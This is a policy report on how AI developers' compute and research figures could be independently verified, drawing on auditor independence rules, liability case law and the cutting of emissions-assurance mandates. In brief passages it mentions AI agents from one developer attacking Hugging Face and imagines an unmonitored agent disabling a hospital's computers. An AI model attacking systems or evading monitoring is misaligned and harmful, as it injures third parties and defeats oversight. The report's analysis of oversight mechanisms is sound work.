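On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Sarbanes-Oxley has the same main elements, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could check a company's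 compute figures under the accord if the company put them in scope. The accord probably wouldn't excuse a developer from the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts federal rules in place of its own only if they require independent audits.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used for training, but it doesn't require an outside audit of that figure. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 FLOP trigger. The Commission can demand the documentation, fine a company for supplying incorrect information and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Unlike an auditor, it doesn't have to examine any particular figure, and it publishes no opinion on the ones it accepts.

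The Commission's 2025 guidelines for these developers are probably the closest thing to official criteria for a compute figure. They describe how to calculate training compute and accept an estimate that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. That margin is generous near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25. The guidelines don't cover how a developer divides its research compute.

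### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer all year, with access like an employee's, whereas annual auditors do much of their work after the events they are checking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to taking on embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to match this. Anthropic has also pledged that its embedded evaluators will monitor the metrics it publishes. California has considered making the practice compulsory. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), the proposals before the expert group in September included embedding third parties to verify developers' safety frameworks and assess their safety evaluations.

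Constant access would solve several problems with checking compute and agent logs. The evaluator could receive the log's tree heads as they are issued, classify jobs while the researchers who ran them still remember what they were for, and plant test violations at unpredictable times. The evaluator would probably also notice when a new cluster arrived.

Monitoring a metric is different from giving an opinion on it. METR has come closest to giving an opinion so far, spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and producing its own estimate of acceleration. That estimate was more informative than signing off on Anthropic's figure of 1.7 would have been. However, nobody had set the criteria in advance, so METR could disagree with the 1.7 but not call it a misstatement.

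Checking figures also takes different skills from evaluating models. An evaluator who is good at spotting deceptive behaviour in agents may never have reconciled a scheduler's records with a cloud invoice, and few accountants could judge whether a training run was safety research. A developer that wants its embedded evaluators to vouch for its figures would probably need both kinds of people.

### Who pays, and who may publish

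Evaluators can depend on developers without taking fees from them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers to keep working with them (CalMatters). METR used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI (prepaid use of its models) to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That amount is within the range estimated for an entire audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level.

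METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. If the two shared a blind spot, the reviewing model could have missed what METR was looking for. A competitor's model would avoid this, but OpenAI would be unlikely to send its internal logs to a competitor. An evaluator could instead run an openly available model on its own machines, though it might be less capable. If the evaluator does need the developer's credits, the contract should fix the amount before the work starts, so that the developer can't end an awkward investigation by withdrawing the credits.

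The new AI laws contain only some of the rules that protect financial auditors' independence from the clients who pay them.

| Risk to independence | Auditors of US-listed companies | Illinois audits | California's registered AI auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers choose their own auditor | Independent directors choose | The developer chooses | No rule |
| Financial interest in the client | Banned | Banned in both directions | Banned if it would impair independence |
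| Checking one's own work | Banned, along with many kinds of consulting | Auditor must disclose conflicts | Banned |
| Taking a job with the client | One-year wait before senior finance posts | Auditor must disclose conflicts | No job talks during the audit, no wait afterwards |
| Growing too close | Lead partner changes after five years | No rule | No rule |
| Nobody checks the auditor | PCAOB inspects audit files | No rule | State may investigate complaints |

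An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have made AI auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited. The final version lets them start the day after the audit ends. This seems a serious gap, because the people qualified to audit an AI developer are often those it most wants to hire.

Another safeguard, the limit on fees from a single client, would be hard to copy. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm must generally give up a listed audit client that has supplied more than 15% of its fees for five years in a row. An evaluator that earned equal fees from six developers and had no other income would get almost 17% from each, so a specialist in frontier AI could exceed the limit with every client. Large accounting firms could easily stay under it, but they have less expertise in AI.

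California's plan suggests considering a different remedy, in which state officials would assign evaluators to developers. The Gujarat experiment, in which researchers assigned auditors at random, gives this some support, but Gujarat had many more auditors. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, the same few groups would rotate among the same few companies. Even so, an evaluator would not lose the next job for giving an unwelcome opinion.

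The dispute over publication is easier to settle for figures than for general safety reviews. In Illinois the developer publishes the auditor's report within 30 days, after removing trade secrets and sensitive security information. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. State officials also get a redacted copy. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that redaction can remove a lot from a report whose value lies in its evidence and reasoning. An opinion on a number needs fewer redactions, because the practitioner can keep the evidence confidential and publish only the figure, the criteria and her conclusion. The contract would have to stop the developer from changing or redacting those three. Otherwise, if she concluded that the total is right "except for" one cluster, the developer could remove the exception.

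### Which arrangements could produce an opinion on a number

A developer could hire an accounting firm now to examine its total chip-hours and give an opinion on them under existing attestation standards, without a new law. Each of the other arrangements would need something more.

| Arrangement | What it produces | What an opinion on a figure would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | A conclusion on compliance, mostly with the developer's own framework | A rule that puts published figures in scope |
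| California's two laws, from 2028 and 2029 | Designated and registered auditors | A duty to report a figure and have it checked |
| California's November plan | A disclosure of compute used for automation, and licensed verifiers | Legislation, a definition of automation, and an instruction to verify the disclosure |
| White House accord | An external auditor, in a voluntary scheme | Figures in scope and a published conclusion |
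| EU AI Act | Documented training compute that a regulator may check | An independent practitioner and a narrower margin than 30% |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuous access and informed criticism | Criteria fixed in advance and a signed conclusion |

Embedded evaluators could probably provide assurance of the figures soonest, because they would already have the access that takes an outside practitioner longest to negotiate. Anthropic could write down how it calculates the block rate or the compute share, let the evaluators test the calculation for a quarter, and ask them or an accounting firm working with them to sign a conclusion. The Illinois audit has more legal force, but it would cover the figures only through the false-statement ban or a framework that contains numbers.

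None of these arrangements has shared criteria for the figures that involve judgement. Someone has to decide which jobs are safety research, whether an experiment that an agent launched counts as automation, what counts as one piece of work when calculating the share led by AI, and how large an error must be to matter. Each developer could write its own rules, and a practitioner could attest that a figure followed them, but users couldn't compare figures from developers that used different rules.

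The working groups that California must convene under SB 813 could start on this. They must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and under the law the state is to align its procedures with existing assurance standards where practicable. The groups' task is to help identify standards for choosing verifiers, so the state would have to widen that task to cover figures. California's deadline for its rules on verifiers is 1 January 2028, the day the audit duty in Illinois begins, so the first auditors in Illinois may have to start work without common criteria.

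## Auditors' liability and their willingness to sign

If the first auditors in Illinois have to start work without common criteria, they will also want to know who can sue them over a mistake. A client can sue its auditor for careless work because they have a contract. The difficult cases involve people who relied on what the auditor signed but never hired her.

### Lenders the auditor never met

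In January 1924 Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, hired the accounting firm Touche, Niven to certify its balance sheet. The firm knew that Stern would show the certificate to lenders, and supplied 32 copies. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. One of its employees had entered $706,843 of fictitious sales in the ledger, and the auditors never checked the entry against the other books. A lender called Ultramares, which nobody had mentioned to the auditors, relied on one of the copies and lost money when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

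In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals accepted that a jury could find the audit careless, but ruled that Ultramares could not recover for carelessness. Otherwise, he wrote, a single slip could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seller of beans asked public weighers to certify the weight for the buyer. The certified weight was wrong, and the weighers had to compensate the buyer because the purpose of the weighing was to inform that buyer.

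Auditors remained liable for fraud, and Cardozo sent that claim back for trial. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the books, and a jury could find that it had never checked. Claiming knowledge one doesn't have can be fraud even if one believes the claim. The auditors said they had sampled about 200 invoices, but they didn't say that the sample included any of the 17 behind the fictitious sales. An AI evaluator who certified that an agent log matched a second ledger, but never compared the two, could face the same claim.

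New York later relaxed its rule slightly. Under *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), a lender can sue for carelessness if the auditors knew what the report was for, knew that this lender would rely on it, and did something to show they understood this. The court allowed a claim by a lender that had met the auditors and talked with them regularly, and dismissed one by a lender that had not dealt with them directly. Lawyers call this rule near-privity, after privity, the relationship between the parties to a contract.

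### Users the auditor expected

Many American courts follow a middle position from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information is liable to the limited group she means to guide, or knows her client means to guide, in a particular kind of transaction. If a company tells its auditor that it needs the audit to borrow $50,000, she can be liable to whichever bank lends the money, even if the company had named a different one. If the company doesn't mention a purpose, she generally isn't liable to the bank, even though she knows companies show audits to banks. Starting with New Jersey in 1983, a few states went further and allowed claims from users the auditor should have foreseen.

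The California Supreme Court chose the middle position in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). Osborne Computer, a maker of portable computers, was planning to go public in 1983. The accounting firm Arthur Young gave a clean opinion on its 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million. An expert witness for the investors later listed over 40 failings in the audit and put the true result at a loss of more than $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended telling the board about weaknesses in the company's controls, but the firm didn't. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983, and a jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million.

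The court overturned the award. It reasoned that the client writes the accounts, but the auditor is often the only solvent party left to sue. In the court's view, investors and lenders could protect themselves by commissioning their own checks or negotiating better terms. It also expected wider liability to make audits scarcer and more expensive without making them much better.

### What the report was for

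English courts also look closely at the purpose of an audit. Caparo Industries bought shares in Fidelity, whose accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, and then took it over. Fidelity had actually lost over £400,000, according to E-Law Resources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*, and Caparo sued the auditors. The House of Lords held in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990) that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, even for shares it bought when it was already a shareholder. The law required the audit to help shareholders exercise their rights together at the general meeting, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

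A regulator can rely on the same test. Maitland Chambers' *The Law Society v KPMG Peat Marwick & Ors* summarises a 2000 case about accountants who reported on solicitors' accounts to the Law Society, which then regulated solicitors. The Court of Appeal held that the accountants owed the Law Society a duty of care because it used their reports to decide when to intervene to protect its compensation fund.

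This is probably the closest precedent for a practitioner who reports to an AI regulator, but the Law Society could show that its fund had lost money. A regulator that took no action against a developer because it relied on a false compute figure might have no financial loss to claim.

### Auditors named in a prospectus

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 imposes much wider liability for the registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public. If an accountant agrees to be named as having certified part of it, and that part is materially false, people who bought the securities can sue her. To escape liability, she has to prove that she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. The damages can't exceed the buyers' losses or the size of the offering.

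Section 11 liability matters for AI figures because developers are going public. Suppose a developer's registration statement misstates the share of research that its AI leads, and a practitioner has consented to being named as having certified that figure. If investors buy $20 billion of shares and the price falls 5% when the error comes out, they could claim up to $1 billion from the practitioner and the other defendants. Section 11 wouldn't apply if the figure appeared only in a post on the developer's website, so a practitioner might reasonably agree to sign it for the post but not for the registration statement.

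The SEC faced a similar problem in its 2024 climate rule, which never took effect. The rule would have required many large companies to obtain limited assurance on their greenhouse-gas emissions, and the largest to move to reasonable assurance later. It exempted providers of limited assurance, but not providers of reasonable assurance, from expert liability under Section 11. American accountants who review quarterly accounts already had a similar exemption.

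### How practitioners limit their exposure

Practitioners who fear a lawsuit can charge more or refuse the work. Shu (2000) found that auditors were more likely to resign when a client's legal risk rose.

In July 2010, after Congress removed the rule that had shielded them from liability under Section 11, bond-rating agencies collectively refused to let companies include their ratings in registration statements. Some offerings of asset-backed bonds had to include ratings, so that market stalled until SEC staff waived the requirement. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists warned that AI audits could repeat another bond-market mistake, letting sellers shop around for the rating they want. The 2010 episode suggests adding liability wouldn't necessarily solve that problem, because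 the raters may withdraw.

A practitioner can also accept the work but promise less. She might attest only to chip-hours in named clusters, or give only limited assurance. She can also restrict the report to named readers, as auditors do with SOC 2 reports. British auditors routinely add a paragraph accepting responsibility only to the company and its shareholders as a body. They adopted it after a Scottish court in 2002 counted the absence of such a disclaimer in favour of a bank that was suing an auditor.

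In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out specific steps agreed with the client and reports what she found, without giving an opinion. If a developer reports the share of its compute used for safety, the steps might be to select 80 jobs by a stated method and compare each job's project tag with an approved list. Her report might state that three tags differed from the list, without concluding whether the reported share is right.

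An auditor who only carries out agreed steps and reports the results makes few judgements that anyone could dispute, so her position is closer to that of the bean weighers in Glanzer v. Shepard. But readers then have to decide whether the steps were adequate, and the developer could propose steps that avoid the weakest part of its figure. A regulator could fix this by writing the steps itself.

### Whether liability improves audits

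In *Bily*, the California Supreme Court noted that nobody had shown it data to support the claim that liability makes auditors more careful. Its own prediction that liability would make audits scarcer rested largely on legal commentary.

Later studies give some support to the case for liability. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) compared audits of the same companies before and after they went public. The earlier audits came under Section 11 and the later ones under a more lenient law. Accounts were more cautious and audit fees higher under Section 11, but going public changes a company in other ways, so liability may not explain the whole difference. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) found that auditors of struggling companies were more likely to warn of possible failure when the company was based in a state with broader auditor liability to third parties.

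The threat to auditors' personal wealth may matter less. Lennox and Li (2012) found no fall in audit quality after Britain let audit firms protect their partners' personal assets.

All these studies concern financial audits, which have detailed standards. In *Bily*, the court quoted the legal economist Daniel Fischel, who defined the deterrent effect of liability as the difference between the chance of being held liable after poor work and the chance after good work. Vague criteria shrink this difference because a careful practitioner can't easily prove she was right.

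Suppose one engagement in ten leads to a $10 million lawsuit, and a careless practitioner loses 60% of these cases. A careful practitioner loses 5% of them if the criteria are clear and 40% if they are vague.

| Criteria | Expected cost per engagement, careful | Expected cost per engagement, careless | Saved by being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | $50,000 | $600,000 | $550,000 |
| Vague | $400,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |

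If careful work costs an extra $300,000, it pays only when the criteria are clear. With vague criteria, the practitioner would do better to cut corners or turn the job down. The example leaves out the lawsuits that careful work avoids by preventing some errors, but vague criteria weaken that benefit too.

Courts judge carelessness against what competent members of the profession would do. Even in accounting, where a standard guide to the auditing rules ran to more than 1,000 pages, the California court thought that few audits would be immune from criticism in hindsight. The Illinois law requires AI auditors to have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But experts still disagree about which jobs count as safety research, so each side in a lawsuit could easily find an expert to support it.

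The case for liability is still strong. Auditors in Gujarat reported more accurately after researchers changed how they were paid and checked, which suggests that auditors respond to consequences. Readers have little reason to trust a figure signed by someone who would lose nothing if it were false. The threat of liability could also speed up the writing of criteria, since a practitioner who refuses to sign a vague figure gives the developer a reason to define it.

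### Who could sue over an AI figure

AI figures have more varied users than company accounts, and most of them would struggle to recover anything for a careless error.

| User | Possible result of a wrong figure | Claim against a careless practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of newly issued shares | Overpays | Strong, if the registration statement names her |
| Lender or investor she knew would rely on it | Takes too much risk | Good under the Restatement |
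| Regulator | Fails to act | Possible, but it may have no financial loss |
| Rival developer | Speeds up or slows down its research | Weak, unless she reported for its benefit |
| Member of the public | Supports the wrong policy | Very weak |

These limits apply to financial losses. The Restatement has a separate rule for careless false information that leads to physical injury, and it can cover people the speaker should have expected to be in danger. Suppose a practitioner wrongly confirms that monitors screen every agent, so the developer leaves one platform unmonitored, and an agent there disables a hospital's computers. Injured patients could try to sue the practitioner, but they would have to prove that an accurate report would have prevented the attack. An error in the reported share of compute used for safety is much less directly connected to any injury.

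### What small evaluators could pay or insure

The $4.3 million award in *Bily* is about seven times the highest estimated price of an audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level. A global accounting firm could pay an award that size, but a nonprofit evaluator might have to close. Liability beyond what an evaluator can pay adds little deterrence and does not compensate injured people.

Insurance would make auditors more willing to sign, but insurers set premiums from past claims, and there is almost no record of claims over the figures AI developers report. Some insurers have moved to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, while others sell cover for them. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for losses when AI tools perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with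 audits against its own standard. These products cover failures of AI systems, so an evaluator who signs a wrong compute figure would need professional liability insurance instead.

Accounting firms were also entering the market. PwC launched its Assurance for AI service in 2025, and other large firms were developing their own. These services mainly cover the AI systems that businesses build or use. Checking a frontier developer's research figures would require some of the same skills, but the firm would also have to judge what the research was for.

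### Liability terms in the AI laws

Under an early version of California's SB 813, a court hearing a claim for injury or property damage would have presumed that an AI developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the other side proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". It would have given developers a strong reason to buy certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. The official summary of the enacted law, which CalMatters reproduces, contains no such presumption.

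The shield would not have covered the certifiers, who could have faced more lawsuits if injured people found it harder to sue developers.

The Illinois law imposes penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Carahsoft, a technology distributor, only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and it creates no private right to sue. Other legal claims against an auditor may still be possible. A separate Illinois statute protects licensed accountants from most claims by people outside the contract, except for fraud or where the accountant knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence the person suing. Specialist AI evaluators without an accounting licence don't get this protection, so they could face wider liability than large accounting firms for the same audit.

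### Caps and other compromises

Germany caps an auditor's liability for ordinary carelessness at €16 million for audits of listed companies and €1.5 million for audits of most smaller companies. It raised the cap for listed companies from €4 million in 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in an accounting fraud. Auditors of listed companies face unlimited liability for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The caps apply to claims by the audited company, and outside investors have few ways to sue an auditor who was merely careless.

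A cap on damages makes an evaluator's liability easier to price and insure, while still giving the evaluator a reason to be careful. For AI figures, a law could, for example, limit damages to ten times the fee, with no limit for fraud or recklessness. An evaluator paid $600,000 would then owe at most $6 million for an honest mistake. The cap should be based on fees from the developer's whole corporate group, or an evaluator could lower it by splitting the work into small contracts.

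The law could also treat figures differently according to how much judgement they need. Counting chip-hours in named clusters takes little, so a practitioner could fairly accept ordinary liability to the users named in her report. For the safety share or the AI-led share of research, she could be liable only for bad faith or recklessness until common criteria exist. This exemption should have an end date, because developers and practitioners would otherwise have little reason to finish the criteria. The SEC's climate rule similarly exempted from Section 11 only the limited assurance that companies would obtain first.

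An industry-wide fund could cover claims against evaluators. Siegel-Singh suggested that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The same pool could buy insurance for approved evaluators, so that a small nonprofit could sign without the risk that one mistake would close it. Evaluators should still pay part of each claim themselves, and the pool should charge more to those whose figures have turned out wrong.

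## How sustainability assurance mandates were delayed and cut

A law requiring assurance would give practitioners steady work and, in time, give insurers a record of claims, but legislators, regulators and courts can weaken it before it has much effect. Between 2022 and 2024 the European Union, California and the SEC each adopted rules that would have required large companies to hire a practitioner to check their greenhouse-gas figures, first with limited assurance and later, at least for some of them, with the fuller testing of reasonable assurance. By November 2026 only California's law still included the reasonable assurance stage, and a lawsuit threatened the whole law.

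### The European Union

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of December 2022 applied to companies in stages. Large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees had to report on the 2024 financial year, other large companies on 2025, and smaller listed companies on 2026. The European Commission expected about 50,000 companies to report eventually, with limited assurance from the first report. The Commission was to adopt a limited-assurance standard by 1 October 2026 and a reasonable-assurance standard by 1 October 2028, the latter only if it found this feasible for auditors and companies.

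| Date | Change | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Directive 2025/794, known as "stop-the-clock", postponed the second and third groups by two years | Two years of assured reports from most of the companies covered |
| February 2026 | Directive 2026/470 limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million | Reports from most of the 50,000 companies, including every small listed one |
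| February 2026 | The same directive dropped the reasonable-assurance standard | Any planned move to the higher level |
| February 2026 | It also moved the limited-assurance standard to 1 July 2027 | A further round of reports checked without a common standard |

The Commission estimated that its first proposal, which had the same employee threshold but a much lower turnover threshold, would exempt about 80% of companies. The final version exempts more. It took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law, according to A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ* (2026).

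The preamble to *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) says the European Union dropped reasonable assurance to avoid raising companies' assurance costs. It defends the narrower coverage by arguing that the largest companies have the greatest impact and can best afford to report.

The Commission got nine more months to write the limited-assurance standard because companies had complained about the work of their assurance providers. This reason is odd, since the preamble accepts that the lack of a common standard contributed to the problem. Reports on 2024, 2025 and 2026 will mostly have come out by the new deadline, so practitioners will have checked three rounds of reports under differing national rules, instead of two under the original deadline.

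Some companies will drop out of mandatory reporting soon after starting. For example, a listed company with 800 employees that published its first report for 2024 falls outside the new limits from 2027, and its government may exempt it for 2025 and 2026 as well. It could then stop after one report, leaving readers with no trend to follow.

The directive also reduced what a practitioner can ask for. Suppliers with up to 1,000 employees may refuse to give a reporting company more information than a voluntary standard covers. The company can use estimates instead, and its practitioner has to respect the supplier's right to refuse. A firm now needs only one specially qualified partner to do this work, and for some years European regulators will not oversee auditors from outside the EU.

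### California

California's SB 253, which Governor Newsom signed on 7 October 2023, requires American companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report their emissions every year. The court hearing the challenge to the law estimated that it covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The law scheduled Scope 1 and 2 reports with limited assurance for 2026, Scope 3 reports for 2027, and reasonable assurance on Scopes 1 and 2 for 2030.

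California's Air Resources Board was due to finish the detailed rules by January 2025. Legislators gave it six more months, and it missed that date too. It proposed a first filing deadline of 30 June 2026, then announced at a workshop that this would become 10 August, as Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025) reported. The final deadline was 10 November. The rules took effect on 12 October, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), 29 days before companies had to file.

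The Board also decided not to require assurance in the first year, and said it would not punish companies for incomplete reports if they made an honest effort with the data they had. These concessions hurt readers more than the delay of a few months did, because the reports still cover 2025 but nobody independent had to check them. If Corbel had been large enough to file, the errors involving its missing gas bill and its forklifts would have gone into the state's records unnoticed, and next year's figures would be compared with a wrong starting point.

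A companion law, SB 261, requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. A federal appeals court suspended it in November 2025, before the first reports were due.

### The SEC's climate rule

The SEC's proposed rule of March 2022 would have required many listed companies to report Scope 3 emissions, and the larger ones to move from limited to reasonable assurance on Scopes 1 and 2 within two years. The commissioners adopted the final rule on 6 March 2024, by three votes to two. It dropped Scope 3, excused smaller companies from reporting emissions, and required the others to report only if their emissions were material to investors. The largest companies would have needed limited assurance for financial years beginning in 2029 and reasonable assurance for those beginning in 2033.

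Business groups and Republican-led states sued at once to block the SEC's climate disclosure rule, while some environmental groups sued because they thought it too weak. On 4 April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule until the courts decided. On 27 March 2025, under a new administration, the commissioners voted to stop defending it. Several Democratic-led states had joined the case to defend the rule, but in September 2025 the appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the normal procedure or resumed defending it. No company filed an assured emissions figure under the rule.

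The long timetable probably contributed. A rule whose main requirements take effect in five to nine years must first survive at least one presidential election, and during that time no company has paid for the systems or got used to the checks.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both Californian laws as compelled speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. A trial judge refused to block the laws while the case went on. On 9 November 2026, the day before the first reports were due, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit partly reversed that decision by two votes to one.

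The outcome depended on which test applied to each disclosure. Courts often apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate commercial speech. Under that test, a law must directly advance a substantial state interest without reaching much further than necessary. Most other laws that dictate what people must say face strict scrutiny, which few laws pass. It requires a compelling state interest and a rule drawn as narrowly as possible.

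The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 disclosures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to people deciding whether to invest in it. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets". The court accepted two of California's aims, informing investors and reducing emissions, and credited studies that found that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where reporting was mandatory. It rejected a third aim, preventing misleading claims, because the state had not shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people.

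Scope 3 emissions come from other businesses, so the majority held that reporting them is not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. A company can collect the data from its suppliers and customers or estimate them from industry averages. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement when the state could encourage voluntary reports or publish its own estimates. It also thought the link to investors' decisions was too weak and that California had offered no evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions.

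The choice of test mattered a lot. The business groups had also argued that California could estimate Scope 1 and 2 emissions itself, but that argument failed under the easier test.

The majority thought SB 261 asks companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to give opinions on how climate change should affect their strategy. The majority again applied strict scrutiny, and held that California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

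The Ninth Circuit decided only whether the challengers were likely to succeed, and the trial judge has yet to rule on the merits. He must also decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning that the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. He will probably find that it is, because the law has a severability clause, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). If he finds that it isn't, the Scope 1 and 2 duties could fall too. Judge Mark Bennett, who partly dissented, would have blocked all of SB 253 because, in his view, a fact about a company doesn't become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. Any petition for a rehearing was due by 23 November unless the court extended the time, and the Supreme Court could also take the case.

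### Cost and comparability

Opponents objected to the mandates' cost before anyone could measure it. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the CSRD would cost companies a one-time €1.2 billion plus €3.6 billion a year, about €73,000 a year for each of the 49,000 companies it then expected to cover. In 2025 it estimated that a package of cuts would save €6.3 billion a year, though the package also relaxed several other laws. The Californian plaintiffs told the court that their members were already paying compliance costs they could never recover, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*.

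Assurance seems to be a small part of these costs, at least for emissions. The SEC's 2022 proposal put the median price of assurance on a large company's Scope 1 and 2 figures at $110,000 a year for limited assurance and $175,000 for reasonable assurance. The extra $65,000 is less than 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion. In a 2022 survey by the consultancy ERM, 39 American companies spent an average of $533,000 a year on climate disclosure, including $82,000 on assurance. The survey was small, and its sponsors were a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure and a company that sells carbon-accounting software, but its split between assurance and other costs is close to what the SEC's figures suggest.

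If those numbers are roughly right, dropping reasonable assurance saved much less money than exempting most companies did. The comparison isn't exact, because the CSRD covers many subjects besides emissions, such as working conditions and biodiversity, and a practitioner would need far longer to test them all to the higher level.

A better argument for the cuts is that a law aimed at 50,000 companies can impose work on many more that it doesn't cover. Large companies sent their suppliers long questionnaires to get information for their own reports, and according to the EU's preamble, small firms received disproportionate requests.

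Supporters of the mandates worry most about comparability, because a company that buys assurance voluntarily chooses which figures to have checked, against which standard and how thoroughly. It can also drop the practitioner in a year when the figures look bad. Voluntary assurance was already common. In a series of reports on about 1,400 large companies, the International Federation of Accountants found that the share with assurance on at least some sustainability information rose from 51% in 2019 to 73% in 2023. Opponents can fairly ask why the law should require what most large companies already buy. But a company that had only its electricity use checked would count towards the 73% just as one that had its whole emissions inventory checked would.

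Companies that never volunteer for assurance probably have the most errors. Gipper and colleagues support this with their finding that reporting improved in three EU countries once assurance became compulsory. The accountants' federation's series ends before the cuts, so it can't show whether companies released from the mandate kept paying for assurance.

The cuts also make it harder to compare reports from year to year for the companies that must still publish them. The Commission has adopted shorter reporting standards, but Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* notes that the Commission published no list matching the old data points to the new ones and set no standard numerical thresholds for materiality. Readers comparing a company's 2026 and 2027 reports have to work out which data points still mean the same thing.

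### What this could mean for AI figures

The Ninth Circuit ruled on emissions, so applying its ruling to AI developers is an inference. The table gives the closest match for each figure, assuming a state required developers to publish it.

| AI figure | Closest match | Why the match may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Past compute on the developer's own chips | Scope 1, which survived | Nobody has shown that investors rely on it as they do on emissions |
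| Past compute rented from a cloud company | Scope 2, which survived | The cloud company holds some of the records |
| Compute that partners use to run the developer's models for their own customers | Scope 3, which probably fails | A few partners with exact meters are unlike thousands of suppliers |
| Speedup from AI | SB 261's risk reports, which probably fail | It concerns the past and takes no position on policy |

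A developer's own compute is the closest match to emissions, because chip-hours, like fuel use, are recorded from the company's own operations. The comparison is weaker on the purpose of disclosure. The majority relied on investors' interest in the information, while governments want compute figures mainly because they worry about dangerous AI. A court could decide that a chip-hour total has too little to do with buying shares to be commercial speech, and then apply strict scrutiny. California could reply that preventing a catastrophe is a more compelling interest than informing investors. It would still need evidence that publishing the figure reduces the danger, and no study of AI disclosure provides evidence comparable to the 7% to 8% emissions cuts in this case.

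Requiring a developer to report its partners' compute looks riskier, because the court's objection to "diffuse third-party conduct" would apply at least in part. The objection about accuracy would be weaker, since a cloud company knows how many chip-hours it used to serve a given model. A state could avoid the question by making each company report only the chips it runs or rents, which would also reduce double counting.

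A requirement to report speedup would only partly resemble SB 261. Estimating speedup takes judgement, but the court objected to predictions and contested opinions. Last year's speedup is an uncertain fact about the past, like the Level 3 values that American law already requires companies to publish in their accounts. Requiring developers to forecast when AI will be able to run a laboratory by itself, or to explain how they plan to respond, would be much closer to what the court rejected.

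The share of compute used for safety falls between these cases. The number of hours is a fact, but classifying them as safety research may involve opinion. The majority defended the Scope 1 and 2 rules by stressing that they don't make a company "endorse the State's climate-policy positions". If a state defined safety research, a developer that disagreed with the definition could argue that publishing the resulting 6% would amount to endorsing it. Neutral categories, such as training runs, experiments, evaluations and customer service, would be easier to defend but less informative.

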